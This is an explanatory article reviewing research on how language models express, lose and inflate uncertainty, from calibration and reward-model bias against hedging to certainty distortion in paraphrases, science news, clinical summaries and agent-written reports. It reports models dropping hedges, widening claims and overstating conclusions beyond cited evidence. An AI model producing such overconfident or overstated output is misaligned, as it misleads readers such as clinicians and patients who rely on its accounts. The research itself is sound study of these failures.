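# How a language model's uncertainty is kept or lost inside larger products

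## What uncertainty a model expresses and the route it takes through a product

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Some of its answers are more reliable than others, and the model often gives some sign of which. It may put nearly all its probability on one answer or spread it over several. Its text may also contain a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may", "suggests" or "I am not sure" that marks a claim as less than certain.

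In many products, the model's text passes through other software before anyone reads it. That software can condense the text, copy part of it into a database, or read it aloud. A handoff is the point at which one component passes a result to another, which then relies on it. An uncertainty carrier is whatever conveys the model's uncertainty across a handoff. It can be a phrase, a number, a list of alternatives, or a vector from inside the model. How much uncertainty reaches the person depends on what the model expressed and on every handoff after that.

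### Forms of the signal

Readers normally don't see a model's token probabilities, but researchers can use them to estimate its internal confidence, meaning how strongly it favours an answer. On a multiple-choice question, they can take the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and treat the largest as the model's confidence. They can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the most common answer comes up. Researchers also estimate internal confidence from hidden states, the vectors that a model computes while producing each token.

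A model can also express uncertainty in the text itself. It can state a percentage, hedge, or abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence or its own knowledge is insufficient. The surrounding software can impose an abstention too, through a confidence gate, which is a rule that withholds or replaces an answer when a confidence score falls below a threshold. Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds to a reader, regardless of the model's internal confidence.

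These signals can disagree. The usual test is calibration, which measures how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are correct. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared four of the signals in 23 versions of small and medium open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They grouped the answers by confidence, then averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, hedges, and finally stated percentages, which clustered on multiples of five. The stated signals were also sometimes underconfident, with values below 25% on questions that had only four possible answers.

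Asking the model to express doubt in words also made the internal measure of its uncertainty less accurate. The average error of the letter probabilities rose from 0.11 under a plain prompt to 0.28 when the model also had to produce a hedged answer.

This ranking does not hold in every setting. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and had some of the models write freely, hedges had a slightly lower error than average token probability (0.490 against 0.537), though both errors are large. This is probably because token probabilities in running text partly measure how fluent the wording is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, at least in models trained to follow instructions.

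### One answer about a boiler

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant how long a boiler's warranty lasts. Over ten samples, the model answers "two years" six times and "five years" four times. The model sends on the reply "probably two years, but the manual is ambiguous".

The model's internal confidence in "two years", measured by agreement, is 60%. Its expressed certainty is whatever "probably" conveys to the owner, perhaps 70%. If the reply had been "The warranty lasts two years", the expressed certainty would be much higher, but the internal confidence would still be 60%. Whether the reply is true depends only on the warranty. If the term is actually five years, the reply is wrong, however carefully the model hedged it. Calibration is a property of many answers, so it cannot be judged from this one. Testing it would require collecting a hundred answers in which the model had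 60% confidence and checking whether about sixty were right.

A system's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be of little use for judging a particular answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a level of discrimination typical of published results. Reducing the error rate to 5% through abstention meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. This loss is the main argument for hedging over abstaining, since a hedged answer gives the user the model's best guess and a reason to look further.

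Suppose now that the reply goes on to other software. The next component could turn it into any of these:

- A summary: "The boiler has a two-year warranty."
- A data field: `warranty_years: 2`
- A loudspeaker: "Two years."

Each keeps the model's top answer and loses the four samples that disagreed and the remark about the manual. These losses can be avoided. A summary can keep "probably", and a speaker can add that the manual is unclear. A data field can allow an escape value, such as null or "insufficient_evidence", which a model can enter instead of an answer.

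### Four ways to fail

The signal can fail in four different ways.

**It was never expressed.** The model writes "two years" although four samples in ten went the other way.

A later step in the product can remove uncertainty that the model expressed, as when a summarizer deletes "probably". This is a certainty distortion, a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite meant to preserve meaning. An increase in certainty is called inflation, and a decrease is called deflation.

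**The format had no place for it.** The database accepts a whole number of years and nothing else.

**The uncertainty was shown but not used.** The owner reads the full sentence, never opens the manual, and pays for a repair in the third year. Software can make the same mistake. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how systems use uncertainty, describes groups of AI agents in which one agent treats another's uncertain output as fact, and the errors then cascade.

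Uncertainty can be lost because the model never expressed it or because a later component dropped it, and the two problems need different fixes. A database field that holds only an integer will drop a hedge however well the model words it. Adding a value such as "unknown" lets the field record some uncertainty, but it doesn't help if the model wrote "two years" without a hedge, because later components can preserve only the uncertainty that the model expressed.

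### How well hedges track internal confidence

In early tests, models that were not asked to hedge hardly did. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, scored each answer as one minus the gap between how decisive it sounds and the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict it. Suppose "probably" sounds 70% sure and 12 of the 20 samples do not contradict the boiler reply. That reply then scores 0.9, while a flat "two years" scores 0.6.

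A model that always answers decisively scores 0.5 when scores are averaged evenly over levels of confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and expressed no uncertainty. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges matched confidence only weakly, since models also hedged answers they gave consistently and left inconsistent ones unhedged.

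*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a March 2025 test of chatbots by the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

This kind of scoring holds models to a human reading of their words. A model might use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, and a product could then learn what the word means for that model and translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this weaker requirement of consistency on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they collected the sentences containing a given hedge and averaged the model's internal confidence in them, again measured by agreement among samples. That average is in effect the hedge's meaning for that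 model on that task. They then checked whether the meaning held on new questions and on other tasks, and whether different hedges had different meanings.

Hedges kept fairly consistent meanings within a task. The average confidence for a hedge differed from the confidence of new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. On a different task, the difference grew to between 0.12 and 0.29.

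The differences between hedges were small. Liu and Cohan measured them by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the hedges' averages divided by their mean, and got values from 0.08 to 0.29. If the mean were 80%, a value of 0.2 would put the standard deviation at 16 percentage points. Most models did seem to keep their hedges in a similar order from task to task, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 (1 would be an identical order). But the analysis had counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions, and for most models much of the agreement went away without it:

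| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Spread between hedges | Rank correlation | Same, without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

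So the contrast between hedging and not hedging is most of what stays stable. The ranking among hedges, in which "probably" should express more confidence than "possibly", is much less dependable.

Larger models do not obviously solve this. Within a model family, errors generally shrink with size, but so does the spread. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the smallest errors (0.08 and 0.12) and tied with Gemini-3-Flash for the smallest spread (0.08). The two may be connected, since the confidence behind a hedge is easy to predict if it is nearly the same for every hedge. Prompting did not help either. In earlier work, telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty had made their hedges look more faithful to human readers. When Liu and Cohan told four models this, the spread narrowed in all four.

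The prompt asked for succinct answers with at most one hedge per sentence, so these results may not hold for longer writing, which can convey doubt in other ways. Agreement among samples is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure but reached much the same conclusion. It measured how often answers with a given hedge were correct, in seven models on seven datasets. Using a hedge's past accuracy to estimate confidence on new questions gave an average calibration error of 8% within the same dataset and 18% on another dataset. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage gave an error of 17%.

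Much of the information about uncertainty seems to be lost when a model puts it into words, though models may also lack a usable signal to begin with. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the wording step without relying on the models' internal confidence. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, were given a set of simulated predictions and asked to choose the best description from a fixed list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and to use a similar list for how uncertain the prediction was. The models mostly chose the same phrase when shown the same numbers again, but across different numbers their phrases were often out of order, particularly for uncertainty. Giving them precomputed summary statistics did not fix this.

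*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces models' overstated confidence to a small set of internal components. These components respond to the answer the model has settled on, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

### What preference training does to hedging

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on what people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, this training discourages hedging even when it is warranted.

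Researchers had good evidence of a penalty for hedging by 2024. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had an open reward model score the opening words of possible replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. They also found hedges in 5.02% of the texts that people had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen in the human preference data behind such models, a small but statistically significant difference.

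In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. Reward models rated the copy with the higher confidence score more highly, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models also stated higher confidence after training with reward models than before it.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another*, including one at the top of a standard leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. A sensible reward model would rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of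 22.6%.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues computed the average difference between the reward model's internal vectors for hedged and unhedged answers and subtracted that direction. The corrected models leaned towards direct answers on questions they could rank correctly and hedged answers on the others, with no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The researchers did not test the language models that such reward models train, so they found a pressure against hedging but did not measure the size of its effect.

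Some training recipes deliberately penalise hedging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) includes a penalty for disclaimers such as "My hunch" in counselling replies, on the grounds that they make a response feel less direct and confident. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, limits the number of uncertain phrases according to the caption's length. Each phrase over the limit cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, so five extra phrases leave about 61% of it.

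The second rule addresses a real problem. A model can hedge every claim to avoid being marked down by a strict judge, and readers then can't tell which claims are more doubtful than others. But the penalty depends on the number of hedges, regardless of whether the model was unsure, so it can also fall on a caption with many justified doubts.

Preference training is probably not the only cause of overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures how often an open model made high-confidence errors at each stage of training. The rate rose from 0.28% to 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reached 2.79% in later stages. The first increase therefore came before any preference training.

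Scoring rules also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a right answer instead earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ). In the boiler example, where that chance is 60%, the model should answer if λ is 1 and abstain if λ is 3. Explaining such a penalty in the prompt does not seem to be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test in which 11 frontier models were told the penalty for a wrong answer but rarely abstained reliably.

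Further training does not always harm the signal. In the multilingual comparison by Terranova and colleagues, instruction tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement among samples, but improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. One explanation for such gains, from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), is that the signal already exists in the model after its initial training, and later training changes how the model turns it into stated confidence.

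Models can be trained directly on that translation. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for giving each sentence a confidence score close to the agreement among their samples. Answers counted for more when the model accurately judged how well it had done this. A separate step then turned the scores into hedges. The extra weighting improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and task accuracy held up. The choice of reward seems to matter more than the amount of training.

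### What a preserved hedge is worth

The value of preserving a hedge in a product depends on how informative the hedge is. If a model writes "probably" at both 60% and 95% confidence, the word carries little information even if every component preserves it. Given what Liu and Cohan found, the presence of a hedge is likely to be more informative than the choice of hedge, so a summarizer that changes "probably" to "possibly" may do less damage than one that drops the word. The absence of a hedge deserves less trust, since models have often stated uncertain answers flatly.

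The boiler reply also includes the remark "The manual is ambiguous", which no score for "probably" captures. The remark gives the owner a reason for the doubt and a place to check it, and if it is true, it stays useful however badly the model maps confidence to words. The six-to-four split is a third possible source of information about the model's uncertainty, and it exists before the model chooses any hedge. To use the split, a product would have to sample the model repeatedly, which here takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, and then find a way to pass the count along.

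## How summarizing and rewriting change the certainty of a claim

A summarizer that shortens "probably two years" to "two years" makes the claim more certain by deleting one word. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models make changes like this when they rewrite sentences that people wrote. The model only has to preserve the doubt already in the source text, so the experiment tests this separately from the model's ability to judge its own certainty.

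One of their cases comes from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist noted increased empty space behind the breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, as one possible explanation among others. Asked only to paraphrase this, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, kept the observation but attributed the empty space to COPD. A clinician who reads only the paraphrase might start treating COPD without considering other causes. A check for invented facts could easily miss the change, since the original also mentions COPD.

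### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original x_o and a model's version x_M, Belem and colleagues define the certainty difference as

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o).

A positive δ is inflation and a negative δ is deflation. The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, and it can be split into inflation and deflation. If 30 rewrites in 100 sound more certain than their originals and 15 sound less certain, the rate is 45%, and inflation is twice as common as deflation. The rate ignores the size of each shift, so a small change of emphasis counts as much as a change from "may be" to "is".

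Nobody can observe c directly. The researchers first tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time, but these gave nearly every text a high score. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. So they showed both texts to another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, without saying which was the original, and asked which one presented its main finding more confidently. The model chose from five options, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

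Language model judges can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini every pair in both orders. If its two answers agreed on the direction but not the strength, they used the weaker one. The answers conflicted in 7% to 18% of the science rewrites, depending on the model and the task.

To check the judge against people, the researchers had 129 annotators compare texts from a set of 240 pairs. The annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.25. Because no single person's answers could serve as the standard, the researchers compared each annotator's answers with the average of everyone else's. The typical annotator had a rank correlation of 0.34 with that average, and the model judge had 0.47. This makes the judge reasonable for estimating rates over hundreds of sentences, but it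 would be unreliable for deciding whether one particular sentence had changed.

The judge also sometimes reports a change in certainty when there is none. In an early test, the researchers edited scientific findings to sound more certain, less certain or about the same, and ran the judge on 100 pairs of each kind. It caught 91 of the increases and 99 of the decreases. But it also reported nine increases and four decreases among the pairs that were meant to be equal, and gave conflicting answers on another 25, so even a rewriter that never changed the certainty of a claim would probably not score zero on this measure.

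### How often single sentences change

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for the New York Times and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Inflation per deflation, science | Inflation per deflation, X-ray |
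|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When the models changed the certainty of a claim, they usually raised it. Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama were roughly balanced on science. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

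Every model except Gemini distorted X-ray sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. The difference may come more from the prompts than from the tasks. The simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, while the paraphrasing prompt contained only a request for a one-sentence paraphrase.

If most of the original sentences were hedged, inflation would occur almost automatically, since a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. To rule this out, the researchers ranked the originals by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. On science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but the models deflated only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. On X-ray sentences, the models inflated 25% to 30% of the least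 certain and deflated less than 16% of the most certain, though Llama was again an exception. Claude and Gemini also inflated about 20% of the findings that already sounded confident. In one of these, Gemini changed "show" to "demonstrate".

Most of the shifts were slight. Counting only the pairs that the judge rated clearly different lowered the rates for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. The stricter count seems closer to the number of shifts that would mislead a typical reader, though even a slight shift could matter in a medical report.

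People distort certainty too: the same judge found a shift in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences that came with the scientific findings, about half the rate of the best model on the news task. The comparison is loose, because the human writers did not work from the same instructions and may have known more about the research than one sentence could convey. It still gives a sense of scale, and it suggests that the models were doing more than copying the average habits of science news.

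Larger models did better on some tasks. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The full-size GPT-5.4 did no better overall than its smallest version (46.1% against 44.3%), but its inflation rate was lower (15.1% against 23.2%), and about two thirds of its distortions made findings sound less certain. On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference. Opus 4.7 distorted 27.4% of sentences, close to Haiku's 29.1%.

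### Whole documents and repeated rewrites

A summarizer in a product usually works on more than one sentence, so Belem and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 abstracts of academic papers and the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge first matched each claim in the original to its counterpart in the new version, then compared how certain the two sounded.

The rates were much lower, at 15% to 25% of claims in the abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in the X-ray reports. But the errors in abstracts were more skewed towards overstating certainty, with inflation 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as deflation. In X-ray reports the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

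A full report contains many plain statements that give a rewriter little to distort. These pull down the average distortion, so a lower average does not show that longer texts are safer. The comparison also covers only claims that appear in both versions, so it misses any caveat that the model leaves out altogether. The researchers have not yet tested this version of the judge against human annotators.

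In another test, each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, and so on for five steps, and the judge compared every version with the original. On scientific findings, most of the distortion came at the first step, with little change afterwards. On X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of them after one step and 40% after five, and across the models the inflation rate rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. Deflation stayed roughly flat, so the later steps did not cancel out the earlier inflation.

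In one sentence about small pleural effusions (collections of fluid around the lungs), "could be" became "may be present" in a later version and then "are present". The first change is so slight that a check comparing each version only with the previous one might miss it. Comparing each version with the original would be safer, but the product would have to keep the original.

The X-ray sentences may have kept drifting because they had more hedging expressions to lose, 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. But the two sets differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary the number of hedges on its own. It also did not mix models or tasks within a chain, as many products would.

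### Widening a claim while keeping its hedge

A rewrite can also overstate a finding while keeping its hedge, by widening the claim's scope. Suppose the original sentence is "The drug may have helped the adults in this trial." The rewrite "The drug may help adults" is just as tentative but covers adults who were never in the trial. The rewrite "The drug helped the adults in this trial" keeps the scope but drops the hedge. A test that compares only certainty or only scope could miss one of these changes.

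Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied the widening. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts and 600 of full articles, all from leading science and medical journals. Coders then looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, such as "parental warmth is protective";
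- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have tied it to the people studied;
- a recommendation, where the original only described a result.

A trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

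Across all ten models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts, but the models varied widely. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries of them. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. For most models this backfired, and over the whole set it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The figures below are increases over the original medical abstracts, in percentage points:

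| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more when they try not to, but they did not test this. A third prompt, which told the models to work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

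The human comparison was NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarize new research for other clinicians. Its summaries of 100 articles were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion, compared with the Journal Watch summaries. Journal Watch sets a high standard, however, and a university press office might have done worse.

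The coding recorded only whether the original had drawn a broad conclusion, not whether that conclusion was justified. It was also fairly strict about tense, since many careful writers use the present tense to summarize past results. But the omissions in the dulaglutide summary could matter to a doctor.

Peters and Chin-Yee note that the widened claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A model can apparently preserve scope well but certainty poorly. The Claude models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested stayed closest to the scope of the originals, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated the certainty of 37.5% of the scientific findings in the sentence experiments. This contrast is only suggestive because the versions of Claude and the tasks were different. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes both faults in longer reports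 that AI agents write from many sources. It lists "scope expansion" separately from "premature closure", the use of conclusive phrases such as "definitively proves".

### Lost doubt in clinical notes

In medicine, the difference between "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" can decide whether a patient gets treatment or another scan. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models keep this distinction. The researchers used rules to find 9,184 pairs of a medical concept and a phrase showing its status in 1,200 passages from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They sorted the phrases into five levels: clear denials ("no evidence of"), "likely", "possible", "unclear", and things a doctor only meant to check ("rule out").

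Three models then wrote two texts from each passage, a handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. With an ordinary prompt, between 33% and 55% of the concepts appeared in the output. Of those, only 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty. The models turned another 38% to 45% into definite statements by dropping the phrase that expressed uncertainty. Another 4% to 6% shifted partly towards certainty, and about 2% shifted towards more doubt.

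For all three models, the patient versions kept the original level of certainty less often than the clinicians' summaries did. Losing it is worse in the patient versions, because a patient is less able than a clinician to spot a diagnosis that sounds too definite.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Belem and colleagues, who found distortion in only 2% to 5% of sentences when models rewrote X-ray reports. Both teams used the MIMIC collections of hospital records, and both included rewriting for patients. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Belem and colleagues included every matched sentence, and most sentences in an X-ray report are plain observations, while Du and colleagues counted only concepts that came with a status phrase. Du and colleagues' method may also overstate the loss of doubt, since over a third of their phrases were flat denials and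 two reviewers judged only 82% of the pairs they checked to be correct. Among X-ray sentences that were already tentative, Belem and colleagues found that 25% to 30% became more certain. Together, the studies suggest that these models, with ordinary prompts, made between a quarter and nearly half of tentative clinical statements sound more certain.

Other evaluations of clinical tools mostly measure completeness and accuracy. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch hospital, scored summaries for completeness and correctness, and found the diagnosis or working diagnosis missing from five of the 20 least complete. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, two radiologists rated simplified radiology findings as accurate 85% of the time. Neither result shows how often words like "possible"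 were dropped. Automatic scores can miss this too. When Du and colleagues applied BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, all their outputs scored around 82%, regardless of how well they preserved the uncertainty.

Some hedges in medical reports should be removed. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, distinguishes proper statements of uncertainty from evasive wording that protects the writer, and advises against hedging when the evidence is strong. Removing only the evasive wording might improve a report. But it is often impossible to tell from a sentence alone which kind of hedge it contains, and a language model that sees only the text can't check the image.

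### Possible causes

Compression is the simplest explanation for inflated certainty, but it accounts for at most part of it. A model that shortens a sentence may cut "the evidence suggests that" before it cuts the finding, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to inflate certainty. But news rewriting still increased this inflation after they controlled for length and similarity in meaning. Even among outputs within one word of the original's length, several models inflated certainty in about half of their news rewrites.

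Journalistic style explains some of the rest. Claude and Gemini tended to open their news versions with phrases like "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the original "We find" and distorted less. But the same models also changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of findings when asked only to paraphrase them, which journalistic style cannot explain.

A model might also strengthen claims it agrees with and weaken those it disagrees with. To test this, the researchers asked models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim, then compared the answers with the direction of the distortion. The two were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of about −0.1). This is evidence against agreement as a cause, but familiarity could still be one. A model's training data may include many confident statements about a scientific topic, and the model may reproduce their wording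 whether or not it would endorse the claim. That could explain why general scientific findings were distorted more than observations about a particular patient, though nobody has tested it directly.

Preference training is a plausible cause of lost hedges, since reward models give hedged answers lower scores. But most of the evidence comes from question answering, where the model expresses its own doubt rather than a source's. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models mostly widened claims more than older ones did. ChatGPT-4.5 did better than most of the other new models, and they note that it was still a research preview. They consider this consistent with the idea that tuning for helpfulness causes the widening, but one preview model is weak evidence. A better test would give the same rewriting task to a model before and after preference training.

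*Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, more highly than laypeople and experts did. This may be another reason models widen claims. A model that treats "the drug helps adults" as well supported may be more likely to leave out the details of the trial.

Misunderstanding hedges does not seem to be the main problem. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash single phrases from the clinical notes and asked how certain each one was, it chose the right level 78.4% of the time, although it had the most trouble with "possible". In its ordinary handoff summaries, the same model kept the right level for only 46% of the concepts it included.

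Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of tokens. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend lowering the temperature, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20% across models, compared with sampling at a temperature of 1. Most of the extra distortion was inflation.

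Both results could be right, because the two teams used different models and texts, compared a temperature of 0 with different settings, and measured different things. The increase under greedy decoding also has a plausible explanation. If a model gives "is" a slightly higher probability than "may be" at some point in a sentence, greedy decoding will always choose "is", while sampling will sometimes choose "may be". A product team can't assume that a temperature of 0 will preserve hedges, and would need to test it on its own texts.

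### Asking the rewriter to keep the doubt

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep the original level of certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions.

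The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation about equally, and only the third brought the two into rough balance. In the paraphrases, it cut the share of inflated sentences from 26.7% to 19.4% and the share of deflated ones from about 24% to about 21%, so around 40% still sounded either more certain or less certain than their originals. These errors would roughly cancel in an average over many sentences, but someone reading a single summary doesn't see that average, and an inflated claim about one drug doesn't correct a deflated claim about another.

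Some of that remainder may be noise or trivial, given the judge's false alarms and the small size of most shifts. The 23.9% for news sentences written by people is probably a fairer target than zero, but the instructed models remained well above it.

For the clinical notes, Du and colleagues used a longer instruction that told the models to rely only on the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The share of concepts that kept their original level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, but reached at most 63% in handoff summaries and 48% in patient versions. Even in the best summaries, the models turned about a quarter of the concepts into definite statements.

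These results seem inconsistent with those of Peters and Chin-Yee, whose accuracy prompt backfired. The wording may explain the difference. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not specify what to keep, and a model could treat a broad summary as accurate. The instructions that helped named what might be lost. This explanation is a guess, because the models and measures also differ. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers build in an instruction to report results in the past tense. This would be easy to try, but they have not tested it.

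An instruction to preserve doubt is also of little use if the doubt never reaches the model. Singha Roy and colleagues studied agents that search the web and write cited reports. The agents often worked from short search excerpts, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the documents it cited. The researchers scored how far each conclusion went beyond the evidence in the cited documents, and counted the share that were materially overstated:

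| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions to match the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| With the full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The combination worked far better than either change alone. This is a reason for products that summarize to pass on the full source along with the instruction, at least when the source is short enough.

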